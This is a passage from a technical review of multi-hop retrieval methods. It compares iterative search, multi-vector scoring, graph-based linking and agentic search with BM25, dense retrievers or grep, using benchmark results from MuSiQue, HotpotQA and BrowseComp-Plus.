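Every system that searches in steps did better than a single search on all of these measures. The graph-based systems in the same comparison completed at most 23.1% on MuSiQue within five passages. An encoder with 0.6 billion parameters also beat a 7-billion-parameter language model on MuSiQue, but the encoder had been trained on MuSiQue questions, while Search-R1 and MDR had been trained on HotpotQA.

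The first-five measure also puts Search-R1 at a disadvantage. Search-R1 returns three passages per search, and Qiu and colleagues rank them in the order it found them, so the first five mostly come from its first two searches. When ten passages are counted, its deficit on MuSiQue shrinks from 12.8 points to 10.3. The difference still affects the final answers. When the same language model answered from each system's first five passages, it got 44.1% exactly right with Qiu and colleagues' retriever, 35.5% with Search-R1 and 25.9% with a single search.

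Search-R1 leads on 2Wiki-Long only because of three-step chains. It completed 65.3% of these, compared with 55.6% for Qiu and colleagues' retriever, but none of the other 130 questions. One reason may be that it could search only four times, while the other retriever took eight steps. Its lead is also uncertain, because that retriever's results on 2Wiki-Long had a standard deviation of 5.2 points across five training runs.

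None of the systems handles long chains well. On MuSiQue's four-step questions, every system found all the gold passages in its top five results for less than 7% of the questions. Even from clean states, Qiu and colleagues' first encoder succeeded at only 57% of individual steps on these questions. At that rate, it would complete four steps in a row about 11% of the time.

### Judging passages by what the first search found

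A system can also use the first result to rank the later ones. *BRIDGERAG* (Bacellar, 2026) treats the top passage of the first search as the bridge passage. Llama 3.3 70B uses it and the question to write three new queries, then picks out two names to search for separately. The system pools up to 20 passages from these searches, and the same model scores each one by how well it continues from the bridge passage. If the question is who is married to the actor who played the Terminator, a passage on Maria Shriver looks irrelevant without the one on Arnold Schwarzenegger.

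BridgeRAG's Recall@5 on MuSiQue was 81.5%. A single search with the same encoder, NV-Embed-v2, reached about 70% in a similar test, so the improvement is large, but the bridge-based scoring contributed little of it. Ranking the pool by similarity to the new queries gave 79.4%. Scoring the passages with the language model, without the bridge passage, raised this to 80.9%. Adding the bridge passage gained another half point, which wasn't statistically significant.

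The scoring raised recall from 85.0% to 87.6% on one type of question in 2WikiMultiHopQA, where two chains run side by side, such as which of two films has the director who was born first. Recall stayed about the same on the other types. With two chains, the pool contains passages about many possible directors, and the bridge passage shows which one matters.

Bacellar also examined 50 failures. The first search had picked the wrong bridge passage in 38% of them, the gold passages never reached the candidate pool in 31%, and the language model misjudged the candidates in 22%. BridgeRAG follows only one bridge per question, though nearly half of MuSiQue's questions take three or four steps.

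Yun and Kim's method, contrastive evidence exploration, takes more steps, searching in four rounds. A language model summarises the results of each round before it writes queries for what is still missing. The method reached a complete coverage@10 of 57.0% on MuSiQue. The next best method they tested with the same encoder and language model, a form of query expansion called LameR, reached 39.2%, followed by IRCoT at 37.9% and Self-Ask at 34.5%.

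The "contrastive" part happens before any search. For each passage, the language model writes questions that the passage answers and a similar passage doesn't. For the passage on Quint's birth, one might be "Where was Mara Quint born?", which a passage on Lena Orr's birth can't answer. The system uses these questions to refine the passage's score. Coverage was 57.0% with them and 55.6% without, so they add little compared with the repeated searching. They also take a lot of computation, because the model compares every passage with ten similar ones, or about 100,000 rounds of writing for a collection of 10,000 passages.

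Better coverage doesn't guarantee a correct answer. When Llama 3.1 8B answered from the top five passages, it got 24.0% of the MuSiQue questions exactly right with Yun and Kim's method and 20.5% with LameR, a much smaller difference than in coverage.

### What each question costs, and when to stop

Systems that don't use the language model during the search run far faster. The times in the table come from different hardware, but they differ enough for the comparison to be useful.

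| System | Language model calls per question | Time per question | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single search, Qwen3 0.6B | 0 | 0.02 s | After one search |
| TreeHop | 0 | 0.02–0.07 s | After two or three rounds |
| Qiu and colleagues | 0 | 0.10 s | After four or eight steps |
| BridgeRAG | 3 | 4–5 s | After one round of follow-up searches |
| Search-R1 | about 4 | – | When the model answers, or at a limit |
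| IRCoT | up to 8 | – | At "answer is", or after eight steps |
| Yun and Kim | about 7 | – | After four rounds |

TreeHop's searches can branch, since every passage can produce a new query. To limit the branches, it drops any that lead to a passage it has already retrieved and continues with only the best few in each round. Li and colleagues compared it with two other methods, one of which calls a language model in every round, and those two took 2.8 to 7.3 seconds.

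Most of these systems stop after a fixed number of steps, which is more than short questions need and may be too few for long ones. In IRCoT and Search-R1, the language model's output determines when to stop, so the number of steps can vary with the question, but the search also ends if the model guesses an answer too early. A cutoff on the cosine score would work poorly, because each step has a new query and scores from different queries aren't comparable. Q-RAG's scores suit this better because they estimate how likely the chain is to succeed, and Sorokin and colleagues tried stopping when the score crossed a threshold.

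Sorokin and colleagues also tested Q-RAG with more steps than the questions needed. On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, it found both gold passages 83.2% of the time in two steps, 93.5% in three and 97.8% in five. The extra steps gave it a chance to recover from a mistake, but each one also added a passage that the answer didn't need. These extra passages did little harm to the answers. When Qwen3-14B wrote them, the share that were exactly correct rose from 55.6% after two steps to 58.4% after five. Two other Qwen3 models, one smaller and one larger, did best after four steps and lost at most about one percentage point at the fifth.

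## Can better scoring or links between passages make up for a poor query?

Searching in steps takes several rounds and often several calls to a language model. Other methods keep the original question and either change how the system scores passages or link related passages before anyone asks a question.

### Two needs and one query vector

The question "Were Mara Quint and Lena Orr born in the same city?" names both engineers, but a search using a single query vector can still rank the wrong passage first. In a simplified embedding that ignores births, one coordinate stands for Quint and the other for Orr.

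| Passage | Vector | One query vector, (0.71, 0.71) | Better of two query vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quint's biography | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Orr's biography | (0, 1) | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| A dinner that both attended | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The query vector lies midway between the vectors for the two biographies, and so does the vector for the useless passage about the dinner. If we use two query vectors and score each passage by the higher of its two similarities, both biographies rank above the dinner passage.

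More dimensions wouldn't solve this problem for a single vector. The dinner passage's vector is the sum of the two biographies' vectors divided by √2, so its score is always the sum of their scores divided by √2. If both biographies have positive scores, the dinner passage scores higher than at least one of them. This is an extreme case, because real passages rarely lie exactly midway between two others.

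Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Embeddings*, looked for a similar effect in four existing encoders, using questions with several right answers. All four did worse when the gold passages lay further apart. They then built AMER, a language model that encodes a question as several query vectors, taking each vector it outputs as input for the next. Each vector searches separately, and the system takes passages from the result lists in turn, so it doesn't need to compare scores from different query vectors. The gold passages have no natural order, so training pairs them with the query vectors in whichever way gives the lowest loss.

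AMER's first test used artificial data in which each input vector had five targets, spread far apart among 200,000 vectors. AMER retrieved all five every time, while an encoder with one query vector did so at most 21% of the time. The single-vector encoder scored 0% in half of the settings, those where the five targets always averaged to zero. Chen and colleagues found that such an encoder effectively learns the average of its targets.

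On real text the gains were much smaller. AMER improved on the single-vector encoder by a relative 4% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and 21% on QAMPARI, whose questions ask for lists. For the one-third of questions whose gold passages were least similar to each other, the gains were 5% and 145%. The 145% is an average of relative gains over several base models, so a model with a very low starting score could account for much of it. The overall gains were modest partly because gold passages for the same question were close together, with an average cosine of 0.90 on AmbigQA and 0.86 on QAMPARI, compared with 0.77 and 0.74 for passages from different questions.

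Neither dataset tests chains. AMER computes its second vector from its first, without reading any passage, so for the Harlow question its second vector would contain no more information about Quint than any other encoder's. Chen and colleagues mention that the model could take the vector of an actual passage as its next input, which would bring it close to chain retrieval, but they consider this too computationally demanding for training.

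### A vector for every word

ColBERT, a retriever from 2020, keeps a vector for each word piece in both the query and the passage. It compares each query vector with every passage vector, keeps the best match and adds up the results. This score is known as MaxSim:

$$\text{score}(Q,P)=\sum_{q\in Q}\max_{p\in P}\,q\cdot p$$

Here Q is the set of query vectors and P is the set of passage vectors. Theory papers often divide the score by the number of query vectors and call the result Chamfer similarity, which ranks passages in the same order.

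As a simplification, suppose two vectors have a dot product of 1 if they stand for the same word and 0 otherwise. Real models also give related words similar vectors. The table counts matches for the content words of the Harlow question ("engineer", "approved", "Harlow", "bridge" and "born") and the follow-up question ("Mara", "Quint" and "born").

| Passage | Harlow question | "Where was Mara Quint born?" |
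|---|---|---|
| A: Mara Quint approved the Harlow bridge | 3 | 2 |
| B: Mara Quint was born in Leeds | 1 | 3 |
| C: another bridge engineer was born in York | 3 | 1 |

For the follow-up question, MaxSim ranks the right passage first because the name keeps its own vector instead of being averaged with the others. The same property let GTE-ModernColBERT match liked items with profiles on LIMIT. But passage B still ranks last for the Harlow question because the query has no vector for Quint.

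MaxSim doesn't solve the averaging problem either. For the question about Quint and Orr, the dinner passage matches both full names and scores 4, while Quint's birth passage matches "Mara", "Quint" and "born" and scores 3. MaxSim adds up the matches for each part of a query, so it favours a single passage that covers all of them. A question that needs two passages, each covering a different part, requires something like AMER's separate searches or a split into sub-questions.

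### How many dimensions would a single vector need?

Multi-vector retrieval takes more storage and computation, so it would be convenient if one longer vector could give the same scores. An algorithm called MUVERA does this approximately. Jayaram (2026), in *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings*, proved the first lower bound on the length such vectors need. Suppose each text has at most m vectors of length 1, and the single vectors must reproduce every Chamfer score to within ε. The number of dimensions D that is enough for every collection of this kind then satisfies

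$$(\varepsilon^2 m)^{\Omega(1/\varepsilon)}\le D\le m^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$$

The symbols Ω and O omit constant factors. The upper limit comes from MUVERA and holds for collections up to a very large size. The lower limit holds even if someone chooses the single vectors after seeing the whole collection. It relies on the fact that dot products of D-dimensional vectors form a matrix of rank at most D, whereas Jayaram constructed queries and passages whose MaxSim scores no low-rank matrix can approximate.

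*Near-Optimal Dimension Lower Bounds for Single-Vector Embeddings of Maximum Inner Product Similarity* nearly closes the gap by raising the exponent in the lower limit from about 1/ε to almost 1/ε². A Gemini-based agent system at Google found the proof, and the paper's four researchers then verified and edited it.

These proofs concern the scores, but a search only has to put passages in the right order. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) show in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that short single vectors can rank every relevant passage above every irrelevant one in Jayaram's hard collection. But they also prove a separation for rankings, using queries that set several conditions and accept several options for each.

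For example, suppose a shopper wants something in black or cream, made of denim or satin. A black denim jacket and a black and cream wool jacket each match two of these four words, but only the denim jacket meets both conditions. Counting matching words gives both jackets the same score. MaxSim can separate them if the query has one vector for the colours, (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), and one for the materials, (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71), and each jacket has a separate vector for each of its attributes. The denim jacket scores 0.71 + 0.71 ≈ 1.41. The wool jacket scores only 0.71, because MaxSim counts just one match per query vector.

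Agarwal and colleagues prove that with m conditions and 4m² options for each, the number of dimensions that single vectors need grows exponentially with m, while the total size of the multi-vector representation grows only in proportion to m⁶. The single-vector result holds for every way of assigning the vectors, including methods far more sophisticated than counting words. But the constants are so large that even with two conditions, the construction gives each passage about 772 million vectors. The theorem describes how the requirements grow and doesn't show that any practical encoder has reached its limit.

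### The ANDOR benchmark

Agarwal and colleagues built ANDOR to test the same kind of query on real encoders. It has 50,000 descriptions of invented clothing products. Each query sets seven to nine conditions, such as colour, material and season, and lists several acceptable values for each. Exactly two products meet all the conditions, and many others fail only one. The table shows the percentage increase in recall when each text had several vectors instead of one.

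| Comparison | Recall@2 | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|
| GTE-ModernColBERT and Cohere Embed v4, no fine-tuning | 81% | 87% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT and Qwen3 0.6B, no fine-tuning | 352% | 224% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT and Qwen3 0.6B, both fine-tuned | 99% | 56% |
| Jina v4 with several vectors and with one, both fine-tuned | 105% | 62% |

The Jina comparison is the most informative because one network produces both the single-vector and multi-vector outputs, and Agarwal and colleagues trained the two together. After fine-tuning, the single-vector output performed only about as well as the multi-vector output had before fine-tuning.

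Agarwal and colleagues take this as their strongest evidence that the two kinds of representation differ fundamentally, but the versions they compare don't store the same amount of data. Jina's single vector has 2,048 numbers, while the multi-vector version has 128 for each word piece, or 19,200 for a description of 150 word pieces. Some of the advantage could come from the extra numbers rather than from how MaxSim uses them.

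ANDOR also differs from a multi-step question in that all its conditions apply to one product and the query states them all. Multi-vector retrieval suits such queries, and it can help with an individual step of a chain once the system has a query for that step.

### What a reranker can't recover

A reranker uses more information than MaxSim because it processes the question and passage together, but it can reorder only the candidates returned by the first search. In *Association ≠ Similarity*, Dury (2026) retrieved the top 100 of 66,581 passages for each of 7,405 HotpotQA questions and reordered them with a small trained network. For 1,063 questions, the top five lacked a gold passage both before and after reordering. Dury inspected 50 of these questions, and about 40% had a gold passage outside the top 100, so no reranker could have recovered it.

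A longer list of candidates raises the limit on what reranking can achieve. The dense search had a Recall@10 of 0.878 and a Recall@20 of 0.913. Since each question has only two gold passages, a perfect reranker could move every gold passage in the list into the top five, so these figures are the highest Recall@5 it could reach with 10 and 20 candidates.

A needed passage that reaches the list may still look irrelevant. Reordering the 100 candidates with BM25 raised Dury's Recall@5 by less than one point, and giving BM25 more weight lowered it. In *Calibrated Fusion for Heterogeneous Graph-Vector Retrieval in Multi-Hop QA*, Bacellar tested a reranker that reads the question with one passage at a time. Across 66 MuSiQue questions, reranking cut the share with a particular gold passage in the top ten from 78.8% to 9.1%, compared with 39.4% for dense search alone. Bacellar had chosen these questions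 to suit graph search, so a drop this steep is probably not typical. But some drop is to be expected, because a reranker that sees one passage at a time can't identify which engineer's birth matters to the Harlow question.

A model that processes several candidates together can connect a passage that names Quint as the engineer with another that gives Quint's birthplace. Both passages must still be among the candidates, and links between passages can help put them there.

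### Links made before the question arrives

*From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes HippoRAG 2, which builds a graph of the collection in advance. A language model reads each passage and writes its facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Mara Quint, approved, Harlow bridge). Each subject and object becomes a node, and each triple links two nodes. Nodes with very similar embeddings are also linked, because they may be different names for the same thing. Each passage is also a node, linked to the subjects and objects that the model extracted from it.

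The original HippoRAG extracted the entities from the question and started from their nodes. HippoRAG 2 compares the whole question with the triples by embedding similarity, and a language model discards the irrelevant ones. The subjects and objects of the remaining triples become the starting points. For the Harlow question, the triple above would supply both the bridge and the missing name. If no triples remain, the system uses ordinary dense search instead.

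Relevance then spreads through the graph by personalised PageRank. Imagine a walker who begins at one of the starting points and keeps moving along random links, but sometimes jumps back to a starting point. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there. If the walker jumps back half the time, the scores r satisfy

$$r=\tfrac12\,s+\tfrac12\,Mr$$

where s contains the starting weights and M the probabilities of moving from one node to another. In the Harlow archive, passage A links to the bridge and Quint, passage B links to Quint and Leeds, and the two triples link Quint to both the bridge and Leeds. With equal starting weights on the bridge and Quint, passage A scores 0.13, B scores 0.07 and C scores 0, because no link leads to it. HippoRAG 2 also gives every passage some starting weight based on its similarity to the question, so C would get a small score in practice.

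The walker treats all links from Quint alike. A passage about Quint's retirement with the same kind of links as B would get the same graph score, although the question asks about a birth. Glybovets and Makarov point out in *Query-Aware Spreading Activation for Multi-Hop Retrieval over Knowledge Graphs* (2026) that the question affects only the starting points in most graph systems. Their method multiplies the activation each entity receives by the cosine between the entity's description and the question. This raised the F1 score of the answers by 7.4 points on MuSiQue and 3.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and it made retrieval 1.5 to 4.9 times faster because the search followed fewer branches. However, the original HippoRAG still did better on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

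*PropRAG* (Wang, 2025) replaces triples with short, self-contained sentences called propositions. Triples can lose conditions. For example, a model might extract just "drug – reduced – tumour size" from a passage about a drug that shrank tumours only in patients under 50. PropRAG links propositions that share an entity and follows several promising paths at once, scoring each by its similarity to the question. It needs a language model to write the propositions in advance, but doesn't use one during the search.

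A simple way to score a path is to average its passages' vectors and take the cosine between that average and the question. The Harlow question had the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0), passage A had (0.8, 0, 0.6) and passage B had (0, 0.6, 0.8). The average of A and B has a cosine of 0.58 with the question. If A is followed instead by a passage about Quint's retirement, with the vector (0, 0, 1), the cosine is only 0.36. Passage C scores 0.96 by itself but shares no entity with A, so it can't continue the path. B therefore has to outscore only the other passages linked to A, rather than every passage in the archive about an engineer's birth.

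*SAG* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) links passages at search time instead of building a graph in advance. A language model writes a one-sentence summary of each passage and lists its entities, and a database stores both. At search time, SAG finds passages that share an entity with the question or have a similar summary, then looks up other passages that share entities with those. The 100 candidates most similar to the question go to a language model, which reads them together and picks up to five. Ordinary dense search fills the remaining places in a list of ten.

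### How much the links add

The table gives Recall@5 for these systems, all tested on the MuSiQue setup described earlier. Sanchez and Dehnad collected the published figures, which are for the encoder NV-Embed-v2, except for SAG's, which is for the smaller BGE-Large. The other two columns give results from Wu and colleagues, who ran the systems themselves with each encoder.

| System | Published figure | Wu and colleagues, BGE-Large | Wu and colleagues, NV-Embed-v2 |
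|---|---|---|---|
| Dense search | 69.7% | 56.3% | 68.8% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 74.7% | 65.1% | 74.6% |
| PropRAG | 78.3% | – | – |
| SAG | 80.0% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

HippoRAG 2 gained about nine points over dense search with BGE-Large and about six with NV-Embed-v2. In Qiu and colleagues' comparison using the smallest Qwen3 encoder, the best graph-based system beat a single search by only about four points in complete coverage@5. A weak encoder can't fully explain the smaller gain, since HippoRAG 2 gained more with BGE-Large than with the stronger NV-Embed-v2. The measures also differ, and results depend on the language model that extracts and filters the facts.

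SAG's lead comes partly from its links between passages and partly from the language model that picks the final ones. With BGE-Large, Recall@5 fell from 80.4% to 69.4% when Wu and colleagues turned off the step that looks up further passages through shared entities, and to 67.1% when they kept that step but replaced the language model with Qwen3-Reranker-8B, which scores each candidate separately. The links bring the later passages into the list, and a model that reads the candidates together can detect their relevance.

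The final selection also partly explains why SAG's results depend little on the encoder. Wu and colleagues credit the exact matching of entities, which doesn't use embeddings, but the language model that makes the final selection from 100 candidates can also correct a poor initial order. On Wikipedia questions, the model may already know some of the answers. In tests by Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 score of 26.1 on MuSiQue without any passages.

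Links between passages helped most on 2WikiMultiHopQA. With BGE-Large, HippoRAG 2 raised Recall@5 from 69.8% to 90.4% on that benchmark, and from 89.2% to 94.4% on HotpotQA. 2WikiMultiHopQA's questions are based on Wikidata facts, which have the same form as HippoRAG 2's triples, so its results may overstate how well such a graph would capture the connections in contracts or engineering reports.

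Links can also lead to too many passages. In one of Bacellar's tests, the graph returned more than 2,000 candidates per question. Combining its scores with those of dense search lowered the share of questions with a particular gold passage in the top ten from 58.1% to 51.0%. Limiting the graph to its best 30 candidates and giving it less weight raised the share to 60.4%. Some remaining errors came from names such as "United States" and "US", which were listed as separate entities in the graph. SAG has the same problem with "Apple" and "Apple Inc.".

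A larger collection makes irrelevant links more common. When Wu and colleagues expanded the MuSiQue collection from a quarter of its passages to all of them, Recall@5 on a fixed set of questions fell from 87.9% to 82.6% for SAG and from 69.2% to 60.3% for HippoRAG 2. Even the full collection has only 5.64 megabytes of text. Sanchez and Dehnad put the cost of indexing it with PropRAG at about $4. A language model has to read every passage, so at the same rate a terabyte would cost about $700,000.

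### Associations learned from the answers

Dury tried to learn the links more cheaply. The network that reordered the first 100 results in the HotpotQA test has 4.2 million parameters and trains in about two minutes. Its training examples are pairs of passages that are both gold for the same question. The network f learns to transform a passage's vector so that the two passages in a pair end up close together. At search time, the score of passage p for question q is

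$$(1-\lambda)\,q\cdot p+\frac{\lambda}{2}\big(f(q)\cdot p+f(p)\cdot q\big)$$

With λ at 0.5, ordinary similarity and learned association count equally. Recall@5 rose from 0.831 to 0.916 on HotpotQA and from 0.387 to 0.488 on MuSiQue, where the collection had 84,459 passages.

But the training pairs included those from the test questions, so the network had already learned which passages belong together for each of them. Dury reports this and also trained a version without those pairs. That version's Recall@5 on HotpotQA was 0.832 with the best λ and 0.803 with λ at 0.5. On MuSiQue it fell to 0.310, well below ordinary dense search. Dury concludes that the network learns specific pairs rather than a general way of recognising related passages.

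Training this network required knowing which passages answer the test questions, whereas a search index can be built from the passages alone. Dury's comparison of the two is therefore misleading, although both are built for one particular collection. A variant trained on 14,622 pairs from the test questions alone reached 0.915, achieving almost the entire gain. The method could still be useful if people keep asking questions that need the same pairs of passages. Dury suggests getting training pairs from documents that users open together, or from questions written by a language model, but tested neither.

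### Parallel needs and chains

When the needs are parallel, as with Quint and Orr, a system can search for each one separately, using its own query vector or sub-question. Multi-vector scoring makes each search more precise, especially when one passage has to meet several conditions.

For a chain, a graph can supply the missing name because a language model read passage A before anyone asked about the Harlow bridge. A search in steps finds the same name by reading the passage after the question is asked. The two approaches can perform about equally well. With NV-Embed-v2, SAG's Recall@5 on MuSiQue was 81.7%, and BridgeRAG, which writes new queries after its first search, reached 81.5%.

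Links made in advance depend on what the language model extracted. Suppose the passage on the Harlow bridge says only that the county's chief engineer approved it, and another passage says that Quint ran the county's engineering department. A graph built from names might not link the two passages. A system that reads the first passage could search for who held that post, and an encoder might match the two descriptions even though they share few words.

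## Does the retriever still matter when an AI agent writes the queries?

An AI agent can search in steps and reword queries that return nothing useful. For the Harlow question, its second query would contain Mara Quint's name, which suits keyword search. A strong agent might therefore do as well with BM25 as with a dense retriever, or even without a search index. Tests from 2025 and 2026 gave conflicting results, partly because many of them changed both how the agent finds documents and how it reads them.

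### BrowseComp-Plus

BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark from 2025, has 1,266 questions whose answers are short but hard to find on the web. One question describes a publication from before June 2023 that covers cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. One of the publication's three authors was an assistant professor in West Bengal, and another holds a PhD. The answer is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making*, but the question doesn't mention bread.

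Agents usually answer BrowseComp questions using a commercial web search engine, whose contents and ranking method can change without notice. For *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a fixed collection of pages instead, so that they could change the retriever and keep everything else the same. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and had it look for web pages that supported each clue. Fourteen students spent over 400 hours checking and adding to these pages, and 830 questions passed. To add misleading pages, the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, then included the pages Google returned for those.

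The result is 100,195 documents averaging 5,179 words. Answering a question takes about six of them, of which about three contain the answer. The agent's search tool returns the top five documents for each query, cut to their first 512 tokens (word pieces). The table compares BM25 with the dense retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Costs are for all 830 questions.

| Language model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy, BM25 | Accuracy, dense | Searches per question, BM25 / dense | Cost, BM25 / dense |
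|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10.4 / 8.7 | $107 / $90 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11.2 / 10.2 | $2,044 / $1,842 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% | 7.4 / 6.0 | $139 / $100 |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 / 24.0 | $836 / $741 |
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 / 21.7 | $400 / $361 |

All ten models that Chen and colleagues tested did better with the dense retriever. But which retriever does better depends on the questions and the collection. In *SAGE* (2026), another benchmark for research agents, BM25 did much better than the dense retrievers on short-answer questions when the agent was a version of Search-R1, the model trained to search.

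### What repeated searching makes up for

With the whole question as the query, BM25's first 100 results contained 4.7% of the needed documents, and the dense retriever's contained 47.7%. When GPT-5 wrote its own queries, it received a similar number of results over 22 or 23 searches, counting repeats. It found 61.7% of the needed documents with BM25 and 79.0% with the dense retriever, so writing its own queries reduced the gap between the retrievers from 43 points to 17.

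More searching doesn't necessarily reduce the gap further. Chen and colleagues ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B at three levels of reasoning effort, which also changed how often it searched.

| Reasoning effort | Searches per question | Accuracy, BM25 | Accuracy, dense | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | about 2 | 9.5% | 24.9% | 15.4 points |
| Medium | about 10 | 23.7% | 37.6% | 13.9 points |
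| High | about 19 | 28.7% | 42.9% | 14.2 points |

The dense retriever's lead hardly changed. The model did slightly better with two dense searches than with ten BM25 searches, even though it also reasoned less.

Reranking the dense retriever's top 20 documents also raised GPT-4.1's accuracy, from 35.4% to 47.1%. When GPT-4.1 received all the needed documents without having to search, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. It could evidently use the evidence, at least when no irrelevant documents came with it.

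### Better keyword search and better reading

BM25 has settings for how much repeated words count and how strongly it penalises long documents, and the usual values don't suit 5,000-word documents. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) reports that values meant for long documents raised the accuracy of an agent using the smaller gpt-oss-20b by 71% in relative terms.

In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) combined tuned BM25 with better tools for reading. Their agent sees excerpts from the top five documents and can also page through up to 1,000 results and open any document. With GPT-5, it answered 74.6% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly for $95. The researchers also had a newer model grade the answers from Chen and colleagues' GPT-5 runs, and it marked 58.3% correct with BM25 and 73.0% correct with the dense retriever.

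An agent with BM25 can match one with a dense retriever, but this doesn't show that the two retrievers are equally good, because the dense one ran in a simpler agent. Tuning BM25 within Pi-Serini raised accuracy by 18%, which suggests that ranking still mattered. The reading tools probably helped too, because GPT-5 was 16 points more accurate in Pi-Serini than in the simpler BM25 agent, even though it received text from about the same share of the needed documents (62.7% and 61.7%). Running the dense retriever in Pi-Serini would give a fairer comparison.

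Newer systems score higher. Pi-Serini reached 83.1% with GPT-5.5, at a cost of $292. In March, LightOn (2026), a company that develops multi-vector retrievers, reported 87.6% with one that has only 149 million parameters. LightOn says this retriever also needed fewer searches than much larger ones. These scores depend on the language model as well as the retriever, so they don't show which retriever is better.

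### Searching files without an index

Some agents search files directly with grep, a command that finds lines containing an exact word or pattern. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the BrowseComp-Plus documents as files, along with grep and other command-line tools. It answered 80.0% of the questions correctly for $1,016, compared with 69.0% for $1,440 when it used the dense retriever. The file-search version ran in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and the retriever version ran in the benchmark's standard agent, so the search tool was again not the only difference.

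Li and colleagues also tested a much smaller model, GPT-5.4 nano, on 100 of the questions.

| Search tool | Share of answer documents found | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 42.8% | 32% | $0.05 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 56.7% | 45% | $0.05 |
| grep and file reading only | – | 61% | $0.04 |
| All command-line tools | 28.0% | 73% | $0.10 |

The agent with all the command-line tools found the fewest documents containing the answer but got the most questions right. Once it found a useful document, it could search the text for a name or date and read the surrounding lines.

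But the first useful document becomes harder to find as the collection grows. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection to 200,000 documents, Sonnet's accuracy fell by 13.6 points, and its tool calls per question rose from 39 to 87. With 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and the agent ran out of tool calls on 20 of the 100 questions.

*BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) tested the search tool more directly by keeping the agent, the 150 questions and the limit of 80 tool calls the same. On the full collection, the agent scored 36.9 when it searched raw files and 69.4 when it used BM25. Searching raw files was a poor way to find documents, because the agent found at least one gold document for only 39.0% of the questions, while ordinary BM25 without an agent did so for 71.6%. But the agent used the documents it found well. On the questions where each found a gold document, the file-searching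 agent scored 85.9 and ordinary BM25 scored 73.8.

Dense retrieval can also lose accuracy as the collection grows. Chen and colleagues added web pages until their collection had 9.8 million documents. The accuracy of an agent using the Qwen3-32B language model fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the dense retriever and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. They suggest BM25 benefited from better estimates of which words are rare. They tested only weak agents this way, so a stronger agent might respond differently. *CORE* (2026) uses newer versions of the benchmark that have larger collections, including one of 6.1 million Wikipedia articles. These versions would allow a better comparison.

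In small collections, which search method works better can depend on how the agent receives the results. Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, compared grep with vector search on 116 questions about long chat histories, using five language models in two agents each. When the results appeared directly in the conversation, grep did better in all ten combinations, by 2 to 23 points. When the agent had to open a file to see them, vector search did better in five of the ten. This change alone lowered GPT-5.4's score with grep in OpenAI's Codex from 93.1% to 55.2%.

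These chats suit grep because the answers often depend on exact dates, numbers and phrases. In Sen and colleagues' own agent, even the grep runs began with 15 results from a vector search, so they didn't test grep alone. In the same full-history setting, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 76.7% with grep in the first experiment and 94.0% in the second. Differences of a few points between the tools therefore mean little.

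### What coding agents search with

Claude Code has a built-in grep tool, and Codex and Google's Gemini CLI can run grep from the command line. Exact matching works well on code because function and file names are often rare, and an agent can guess them or read them in other files.

*Embeddings vs. Grep* tested how much such guesses help. A language model read a description of a code change and listed names that the relevant files might contain. Adding these names to the query raised BM25's nDCG@10 by 0.11 to 0.19, enough to match or beat the dense retriever on all four sets of Python queries. The same names helped the dense retriever much less. The model may have seen these public projects in training, so its guesses might be worse for private code. In a separate test with 96 agent tasks, the choice of language model mattered more than the choice of search tool.

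Developers report different results. *Embeddings vs. Grep* cites a 2025 report by Chen and Flaherty, who found that embeddings weren't the bottleneck for an agent that fixed software problems using grep and a file-finding command. LightOn says its multi-vector code search tool won 70% of direct comparisons with grep in coding agents. LightOn has an interest in that result, and Chen and Flaherty's account of one agent is weak evidence about others. Neither report is a controlled comparison across agents and projects.

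### Failure to find and failure to use

An agent can also retrieve the right passage and still answer wrongly. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Mo, Mo and Zhu, 2026) tried to separate these errors from failures to find the passage. GPT-4.1 mini answered 2,417 MuSiQue questions in steps, with three passages retrieved for each sub-question it wrote.

For each step, a second copy of the model judged whether all the passages retrieved so far contained the needed fact. This judge received MuSiQue's own sub-question but not the answer, and it agreed with human judgments on 92% of 200 examples. Mo and colleagues call a step a retrieval failure if the gold passage is missing, and an extraction failure if the gold passage is there but the judge can't find the fact in the retrieved passages.

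The system answered 51.9% of the questions correctly with BM25 and 51.2% with the dense retriever Contriever. Extraction failures rose from 598 with BM25 to 725 with Contriever. This doesn't show that dense retrieval makes passages harder to use, because a step can count as an extraction failure only if the system has found the gold passage, and Contriever may have found more of them. Mo and colleagues don't report how many gold passages it found. Contriever also dates from 2022 and was trained without labelled pairs of questions and passages, so the result is weak evidence about current encoders.

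Better ranking did help in the same system. When a reranker chose the best three of BM25's top 20 passages at each step, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 60.9%. Nearly all the improvement came from questions with retrieval failures.

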